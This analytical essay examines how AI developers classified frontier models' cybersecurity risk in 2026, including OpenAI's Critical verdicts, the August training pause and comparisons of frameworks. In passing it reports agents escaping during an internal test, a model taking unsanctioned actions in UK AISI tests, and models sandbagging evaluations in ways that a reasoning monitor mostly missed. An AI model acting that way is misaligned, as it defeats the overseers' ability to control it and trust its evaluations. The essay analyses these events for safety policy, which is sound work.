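Real misuse may also lag behind what models can do in laboratory tests. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The cases show what attackers did with weaker models that were easier to obtain, and give little indication of how often the strongest ones would succeed.

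## How OpenAI classified its models in 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether a model's failures in testing put it below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The classification determines when safeguards must be in place. Staff can train a High model and use it internally before the safeguards are ready. A Critical model also needs them during development, because someone could steal it or it could take harmful actions on its own before its release.

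### Eight decisions in less than a year

| Date | Models | OpenAI's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | All upcoming models | Plan as though each could reach High | Fast-rising scores on contest puzzles |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | First model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | No full exploit for hardened software |
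| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High, below Critical | No critical-severity exploit in standard configurations |
| August 7 | Astra | Cannot rule out Critical | Strong early results and expert assessments |
| September 1 | Astra | Critical | Working exploits for a hardened browser and operating system |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | High, below Critical | No clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol |
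| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | OpenAI's most capable released models for cybersecurity |

The December policy came before OpenAI had treated any model as High for cybersecurity. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and that OpenAI expected the trend to continue. Scores were rising so quickly that one model's classification was a poor guide to the next model's.

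In June, OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol after multi-day tests on hardened software. It also ruled out Critical for Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on tests such as the contest puzzles. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna below Critical based on automated tests, in which GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did worse. Each step is reasonable, but the classifications of the four other models depend partly on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in June, and OpenAI never published how many attempts those involved.

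OpenAI's classification of Astra changed faster. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. It released the model on September 3.

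The cheaper Sol line then reached Critical for cybersecurity too. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, classified both new models at that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Sol to be below Critical only eight weeks earlier.

### Three verdicts and what they triggered

OpenAI has used three verdicts on whether a model meets its Critical threshold: it can rule this out, it cannot rule this out, or the model meets the threshold. If the threshold specified a success rate, these verdicts would correspond to a confidence interval that lies below that rate, includes it, or lies above it. Suppose a model counted as Critical if it broke a certain target in at least 10% of attempts. Twenty-nine straight failures would rule that out at 95% confidence. Ten straight failures would not,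 because they are consistent with success rates of up to 26%. Four successes in ten would show that the model met the threshold, because the exact interval runs from 12% to 74%.

OpenAI doesn't seem to use the verdicts this way. To rule out even a 10% success rate for Sol, it would have needed 29 failed campaigns against the same target, each of which could take days. It seems to use "ruled out" when a serious effort produced no qualifying success, and "cannot rule out" when early results pointed strongly toward one. So far, OpenAI has given a model the middle verdict only when it had positive evidence of danger.

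| Verdict | Effect on development | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Below Critical (GPT-5.6 Sol, June) | Framework required no extra safeguards | Limited preview, then wider release with stronger filters |
| Cannot rule out Critical (Astra, August) | OpenAI paused work that did not meet stricter controls and monitored all agentic use | OpenAI delayed release for more testing |
| Critical (Astra, September) | The August controls stayed in force | Broad release, with advanced cyber work limited to a small group at first |

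OpenAI wrote that the US government had asked it to start the limited June preview with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. The limit did not result from the framework, so access to a model can depend on more than its classification.

OpenAI imposed most of the restrictions on Astra's development with the middle verdict. By September 1, when it confirmed that the model was Critical, the most serious verdict, it had already isolated its test environments, encrypted saved versions of the model and expanded its monitoring. It was also lifting restrictions by then, and had restarted its largest training run on August 28. This is consistent with the framework, which allows work to continue once the safeguards are good enough, however capable the model is.

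Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but at that point the company had said only that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

### The August pause

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

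It is unclear how much the threshold influenced this. The announcement cites both the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. In September, OpenAI described the two weeks as a pause after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems, but in August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. Neither post gives the dates of the pause. If it began as soon as OpenAI understood what had happened, around July 20, it ended before the August 7 verdict.

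In response to the verdict, OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, and a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still paused on August 18. Other work on Astra continued. OpenAI had committed to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could argue that it met this commitment by publishing a list of controls on August 7 and pausing work that fell short of them. A stricter reading might require all development to stop until the company had tested those controls.

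Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) made the broader criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. That claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's July incident, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, although UK AISI had switched off the model's external filters for those tests.

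The new monitoring is probably the most lasting result of August. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems, which review its actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

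An hour is short compared with the roughly 12 hours Astra needed for its kernel exploit. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 160 actions an hour, so a model that already had a way in could do a lot before anyone stopped it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of any model at least as capable as Sol. It classified Sol as High, so it now applies some development safeguards to models below Critical that its framework requires only at Critical. Mistakenly classifying a model as below Critical is therefore less dangerous than it would have been in June.

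### Safeguards at release

When OpenAI released Astra, it had to protect against both misuse by people and unauthorized actions by the model. It extended its monitoring for such actions to most outside use of the model with tools. It also gave a small group of testers access to advanced cyber functions first, and planned to add vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

On requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. If the safeguards hold and OpenAI vets users well, the public gets a much less useful attacking tool than the one OpenAI classified.

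Safeguards can also be unreliable. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. Repeated attempts help people get past safeguards, as they do in attacks on networks. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working against Astra, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The real chance should be lower, because OpenAI ran this test without its other layers of protection.

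OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. Four outside organizations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. That is encouraging, but without knowing how many attempts they made, readers can't tell how rare such a jailbreak would have to be for them to miss it.

### Whether one standard explains the verdicts

OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 to be below Critical because the model had produced no full exploit for hardened software, although it passed 14 of the 15 scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range. Astra failed against every "fully hardened" target in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI judged it Critical, largely because of two exploits it produced under expert supervision.

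One standard can explain these seemingly inconsistent decisions: whether a model has produced at least one complete, severe exploit for well-protected software without expert guidance. Astra had done so, but GPT-5.5 and Sol had not. High range scores don't count toward this standard, because a range's designers build in a route to the objective. Irregular's results don't count against Astra either, because a model that fails to break one target can still meet the standard by breaking another.

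Sol found some serious zero-days in Irregular's tests, including one that let read-only users change or delete data in a widely used database. To place Sol below Critical, OpenAI has to treat these as less than the top severity. The framework partly supports this, because the Critical level requires exploits "of all severity levels".

However, the framework also requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described complete exploits for only two. Astra's successes on Sandbox Bench and in Irregular's tests add to the evidence, but whether they bring the total to "many" depends on how strictly one reads "hardened" and "critical". On a strict reading, "cannot rule out" would still have been the more accurate conclusion in September.

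If OpenAI was too quick to call Astra Critical, it erred on the side of caution. That mistake would mainly have caused delay and extra inconvenience for legitimate users, whereas underrating a dangerous model could have left it with too little protection.

OpenAI's September verdict on GPT-6 Sol suggests a different standard from the one it used in June, when it explained its verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that the model was "unable" to carry out certain attacks. GPT-6 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time in OpenAI's test on 20 recent browser-engine flaws, and OpenAI concluded that "reliable exploitation" of such flaws was still challenging for it. By September, a model could evidently sometimes succeed at a related task and still be classified below Critical.

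Astra scored 31.5% on the same test according to this later comparison, or 39.0% according to its launch page. At either rate, the model is not reliable in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI gave this test much weight, its threshold fell somewhere between a success rate of about one in twenty and one of about one in three. But the test uses known flaws, so it is only indirect evidence for a threshold defined by zero-days, and OpenAI based its classification on all the evidence together.

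### Why ruling out Critical takes more evidence than meeting it

A model is Critical if it meets either of the threshold's two conditions. Explaining its verdict on Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That describes the first condition, on zero-day exploits, so OpenAI did not need to show that Astra could also attack a whole organization.

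To rule out Critical, OpenAI must show that a model meets neither condition, but its main test of Sol mostly addressed zero-days. The best evidence about end-to-end attacks came from "Doing Life", UK AISI's simulated network with antivirus software on every machine. According to OpenAI, Sol never completed it but reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 got that far once.

A success rate near zero is less plausible because three attempts ended so close to the objective. Completing the range would not necessarily have made Sol Critical, because the range is a simplified network and the Critical threshold requires novel strategies. Still, the case for ruling out Critical was weaker for end-to-end attacks than for zero-days.

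Later evidence supported OpenAI's verdicts on both Sol and Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, before an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The 95% interval for its success rate is 72% to 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. Despite the setup error and the lack of a security team, the range comes much closer to testing the threshold's end-to-end condition than the browser exploit did.

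GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range at a median cost of $168 per run, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI classified both models as Critical, the highest level, so the classification doesn't reflect the lower cost.

### Criticisms and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's June assessment remained its most recent on the Critical level for exactly six weeks. On August 7, OpenAI noted that it had assessed Sol as High, and it did not withdraw that assessment. The new assessment did not contradict the old one because it concerned a different model, Astra. The GPT-5.6 system card had also warned that defenders' advantage might shrink as models got better at attacking. But anyone who read "unable" as describing AI in general, rather than three particular models, would have greatly overestimated the time left to prepare.

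Another objection is that OpenAI designs most of the tests, interprets the results and then decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. The public sees only a summary of the internal report on those safeguards. With Astra, the company's verdict delayed its own product, so it was probably not just trying to avoid restrictions. But a Critical rating is also publicity for a model's power, so the company's incentives were mixed.

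When OpenAI released Astra, Irregular was the only outside evaluator whose cyber results it published, and Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. UK AISI also tested Astra, but its contribution to the system card covered how easy the model is to monitor, and it noted that it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent. The strongest outside support for the Critical verdict came from Zero Energy and was not public when customers got the model.

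OpenAI also retired several tests between Sol and Astra. It said its contest puzzles and its test on web-application flaws had become too easy to distinguish between models, which is plausible, since Sol had scored 96.7% on the puzzles. That reason does not apply to VulnLMP, the multi-day test on hardened software, where Sol had not produced a full exploit, and OpenAI gave no separate reason for replacing it. Running Sol through the new expert-led assessment, or Astra through VulnLMP, would have allowed a direct comparison of the two models on the evidence that mattered most.

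Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects the evaluations behind OpenAI's verdicts to become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, and he doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when they mattered most. Some of OpenAI's results support his concern. When researchers told models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behavior.

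OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra underperformed in this way without being told to. If later models did, repeated failures like Sol's in June would no longer be good grounds for classifying them below Critical.

Sol fell below the Critical threshold and Astra did not, but a change in the threshold does not explain the difference. OpenAI promised on August 18 to revise the framework, but in September it quoted the same definition of Critical it had used for Astra on August 7, and in November it was still classifying models as High and Critical. It made bigger changes to how it handled models during development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a new requirement that Astra and similar models pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether they behave as intended, before staff can use them internally.

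## Other risk frameworks, and whether a threshold should state a success rate

OpenAI could classify Astra as Critical based largely on two exploits because OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how often a model must succeed. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, lists the cyber thresholds of six member companies as of January 2026, and none includes a success rate.

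Only one threshold on the list mentions reliability. Meta's second cyber threshold covers the automated discovery and "reliable exploitation" of critical zero-days in popular, well-protected software before defenders can find and patch them. Its first covers an automated end-to-end attack on a well-protected corporate network. One success in fifty attempts could arguably meet the network threshold, but probably not the zero-day one.

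According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies have not settled how much evidence they need to decide that a model has crossed a threshold. They also disagree about what counts as best-practice security, which is the same problem as the disputed meaning of "hardened".

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table compares the cyber provisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, with those of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

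| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | None in this policy; a separate document covers cyber | One, defined by expected harm |
| Early-warning level | None for cyber | An "alert threshold" |
| Safety margin | No fixed margin | A "safety buffer" of unstated size |
| Required success rate | None | None |
| If evidence is inconclusive | No rule for cyber; for listed risks, developers should make a "strong argument" for safety | Further analysis once a model reaches the alert threshold |

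Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In the policy, "catastrophic" refers to the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and cyberattacks alone arguably don't reach that level. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he understands this argument but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risk in practice. In a June proposal for regulating AI developers, Anthropic (2026) listed offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk, so its documents are inconsistent about the risk.

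Anthropic assesses cyber offense under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a California law that took effect in January 2026. Anthropic says the framework sorts capabilities into tiers. It also says its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary and may go further than the law.

The omission from the voluntary policy has practical effects. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only if those risks concern misalignment or automated research. Its commitments to delay development in certain competitive situations apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model's ability to break into banks would not, by itself, trigger either commitment. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

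In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the policy research institute IAPS. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, attributes the decision to the model's cyber capabilities and not to any requirement of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

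Anthropic later made this a regular arrangement. It released its next model for general use as Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk cyber and biology work, and to a small number of trusted partners as Mythos 5, without those safeguards. The restrictions protect against misuse whether or not a formal threshold exists. But without a threshold, outsiders can't tell which test results would have led Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to everyone.

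When evidence about other risks has been inconclusive, Anthropic has sometimes acted as though a model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025, it applied stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to a new model before determining that the model needed them. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

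By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to the company's risk report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", applies to a model that helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on the success rate of attacks, but also on the number of targets, the damage per success and the chance that defenders intervene. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an outside assessment of earlier versions, described Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds as qualitative and noted that the framework omitted details of the analysis behind them.

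A model should reach the alert threshold before it reaches this one. The alert threshold may draw on test results and expert judgment. When a model reaches it, Google DeepMind analyzes how close the model is to the real threshold and prepares a response, usually additional safeguards. If Google DeepMind judges that the model is still far away, it may instead change the alert threshold to keep an appropriate buffer between the two.

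For example, ConductAtlas, a third-party site, quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as saying that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and had also reached the alert threshold, but did not provide enough uplift to meet the full threshold. Google continued to apply safeguards. But once successive models have set off the same alert, the alert no longer shows how much closer each new model has come to the full threshold. Adding a second, higher alert would help, but raising the first one whenever a model reached it would make the warning much less useful.

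Outsiders would have trouble checking such a change. frontierrisk (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April update an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

The update also introduced "tracked" levels for significant risks that fall short of severe. One applies when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control, so inconclusive evidence can be enough to trigger extra risk assessments for misalignment. Cyber has no tracked level, and a model below the full cyber threshold counts as an acceptable risk under the framework, even if Google continues to add safeguards voluntarily.

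For misuse risks, including cyber, Google DeepMind requires an assessment of deployment safeguards only before external release, though it does require protection against theft of the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers development. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to include development, because the agents escaped during an internal test.

### The EU's Code of Practice

In August 2025, METR published an example safety framework that links to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (METR, 2025). A later version, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), takes the perspective of a hypothetical developer. It includes tiers of systemic risk, covers cyber offense and addresses when a risk is acceptable.

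A tier for cyber offense can include a success rate or leave it out, as can a company's own threshold. METR's example also has sections on qualified evaluators, adequate resources, rigorous tests and independent outside assessors. When a model has failed every attempt, these sections may matter more than the wording of a tier, because failure in a hurried test with a small token budget is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The example is METR's suggestion and does not bind any company.

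ConductAtlas argues that disclosing Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber alert engages the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which may impose stricter duties of transparency and risk assessment. If so, a company's decision about an alert level in its own framework could also have legal consequences.

### How large a safety margin would have to be

Google DeepMind's buffer is meant to cover the time between assessments. Suppose the company's threshold were a 50% success rate on a particular kind of attack and it assessed models every six months. The alert would have to trigger at a success rate low enough that models couldn't reach 50% before the next assessment.

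If the odds of success quadruple in about 11 months, as the trend in cyber horizons could imply, they roughly double in six months, and the alert would have to be set at about 32%. If they quadruple in four and a half months, as they did on Irregular's long scenarios, they rise more than sixfold in six months. The alert would then have to be set at about 14%, and ruling out a rate that low takes more failed attempts.

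Neither margin would have worked on Zero Energy, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run. An alert for such a target would have to use results on easier targets or signs of partial progress, such as the number of steps completed.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by how much further the company could scale up a model before reaching a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It dropped the number, and under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 it instead assessed whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

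"Sufficiently far" was more honest than a precise figure with little evidence behind it, but it also made the rule easier to satisfy, because people can agree on a model's test results and still disagree about what the phrase requires. With a sixfold buffer, a critic could at least point out when Anthropic had not met its own standard.

### Any success, a stated rate, or expected harm

One position is that any demonstrated success should count. No company on Frontier Model Forum's list states this as a rule, although OpenAI's verdict on Astra came close, but several published arguments support it. Frontier Model Forum warns that fully autonomous systems could attack many targets continuously and at once, so even a low success rate could produce many break-ins. Google DeepMind notes that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own testers do, and concludes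 that evaluations should be conservative.

The Frontier Model Forum says that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that cyber ranges may misrepresent real attacks because they lack defenders. If any success on any test counted, GPT-5.5 would have crossed the threshold by completing a weakly defended range once. Counting a single success is much more defensible when the target is real software with its normal protections, because such a test removes most of the artificial advantages.

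The opposite view is that a threshold should require a stated success rate. Meta's phrase "reliable exploitation" comes closest, but it has no number. The Frontier Model Forum says that words like "significant" and "meaningful" in current thresholds leave so much to judgment that readers cannot easily compare companies. A number would help with this problem and prevent a company from treating a rare success under ideal conditions as equivalent to a dependable attack.

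Anthropic's experience suggests that numbers in thresholds are hard to maintain. In 2024 it stopped using predefined tests to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, because such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed so often. Its current threshold for automated AI research does include numbers. Models can meet it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, and another way to meet it involves doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

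A cyber success rate would be easier to measure than the rate of AI progress, but it would still depend on the target, token budget and defenses. A company could halve a model's measured rate by choosing harder targets. These are good reasons to publish the test conditions with the number, but not necessarily to give up on numbers.

Google DeepMind's threshold reflects a third position, that developers should judge a model by the harm it adds instead of by its ability. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) likewise defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. It argues that AI making every stage of an attack faster and cheaper is a more pronounced risk than the AI-developed exploits many commentators focus on. A threshold for autonomous success could miss a model that never completes an attack alone but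 makes a thousand criminals twice as productive.

This approach measures what people ultimately care about, but developers have to estimate things they can't observe. The Frontier Model Forum considers capability thresholds a less direct measure of risk but easier to apply. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios "highly uncertain" because historical data is lacking. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide better data on ordinary losses, but an attack severe enough to meet Google DeepMind's threshold would be rare.

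The choice of baseline is another difficulty. When Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, it may consider whether another company's public model has similar capabilities and weaker protections. If so, its own release adds less risk. As open-weight models catch up, every developer could correctly say that its next release adds little risk, even while total harm grows. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing risk. This keeps a company from describing a dangerous situation as safe, though total harm could still grow.

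### 500 targets or one

The value of a success rate depends on what an attacker plans to do with it. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and a criminal uses it once against each of 500 small companies. The expected number of successes is

500 × 0.02 = 10.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 500 fail is about 1 in 24,000. A threshold of 10% success per attempt would classify this model as safe, even though the model would almost certainly break into several companies.

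Now suppose the companies share warnings and block the whole campaign after r failures. If the success rate is p, the expected number of successes is approximately r × p/(1 − p), as long as the criminal doesn't run out of targets first.

| When defenders stop the campaign | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| After 100 failures | 2.0 | 87% |
| After 20 failures | 0.4 | 33% |
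| After 5 failures | 0.1 | 10% |

Stopping the campaign after five failures reduces the expected number of break-ins by about 99%, with no change to the model. But this works only if the defenders act together. If each company blocks only the attack on itself, the criminal can move on to the next one, and the expected number of break-ins remains ten.

Even imperfect coordination helps a lot. If each failure had a 1% chance of ending the campaign, the expected number of successes would fall from ten to about two.

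The average can also conceal very different risks. Suppose all 500 companies use the same software, and the model has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that works against every one of them. The expected number of successes is still ten, but the model will break into either all 500 companies or none. Severe harm is much more likely in this case than if each attack succeeded or failed independently, although a test against one company would give the same 2% in both.

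At a 2% success rate, an attacker with one high-value target and a single try has a 98% chance of failing, and a failure may permanently alert the target. If a success would cause $50 million in damage, the expected damage is $1 million, the same as from ten break-ins at small companies that lose $100,000 each. But this attacker would probably wait for a more reliable model, while the criminal with 500 targets can already make good use of the current one.

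The Frontier Model Forum identifies a related gap in current frameworks. It is unclear how they should weigh many small increases in novices' abilities against a large increase in one attacker's ability to do serious damage. Most frameworks focus on less skilled attackers and generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use AI, even though these groups may be able to cause the most harm. They are also the most likely to choose a single valuable target.

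A threshold therefore needs more than a success rate per attempt. A better one would set a chance of success for a whole campaign, such as at least a 50% chance of one or more successes in 100 attempts, and state how the defenders respond. The model in this example would have an 87% chance if nobody intervened, which meets that threshold, but only a 33% chance if defenders ended the campaign after 20 failures. Testers could measure the success rate per attempt and then calculate the campaign's chance of success under several assumptions about defenders.

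### The costs of each mistake

A developer that misses a dangerous capability may release a model without adequate safeguards. The developer can restrict a closed model later but can't undo attacks that have already happened. IAPS argues that policymakers should treat the growth of AI's cyber capabilities as a national security risk that requires urgent action.

A developer that wrongly assumes a model is dangerous withholds a useful tool from defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws. Defenders can lose a lot even when the developer is right about the danger, because a model that is good at attacking hardened software is probably also good at finding the flaws that need fixing.

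A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the amount of evidence a developer should demand. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous capability, F the cost of restricting a model unnecessarily, and q the probability that the capability is present. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice on average if

q > F/(M + F).

If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, the developer should restrict the model whenever q is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should do so only when q is above 50%.

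Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can break a target in one attempt out of ten, and a 70% chance that it can't break it at all. After ten failures, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 13%. If the developer's cutoff for restricting a model is a 10% chance, it should still restrict this one. After 20 failures, the chance is 5%, and the developer can release it. Another developer with the same initial estimate but a 50% cutoff would have released the model without running any tests.

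Two companies can therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether to release it. When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, readers can't tell whether it disagrees with another company about the model's abilities or only about the release, unless it also explains how it weighs the two mistakes.

Restricted access is a middle option between giving a model to everyone and giving it to no one, and it can reduce the downsides of both. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations, but its security product, Claude Security, uses the same model's capabilities and is available to all Enterprise plan customers. These customers get some of the defensive benefit without direct access to the less restricted model.

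The arrangement works less well for defenders who aren't on the list. Project Glasswing began with a few large technology companies, but a small company or a volunteer open-source maintainer may need the help more. Vetting also takes time that a defender may not have during an attack. Hugging Face could fall back on an open-weight model in July, but a defender that needed the best closed model would have had to arrange access in advance.
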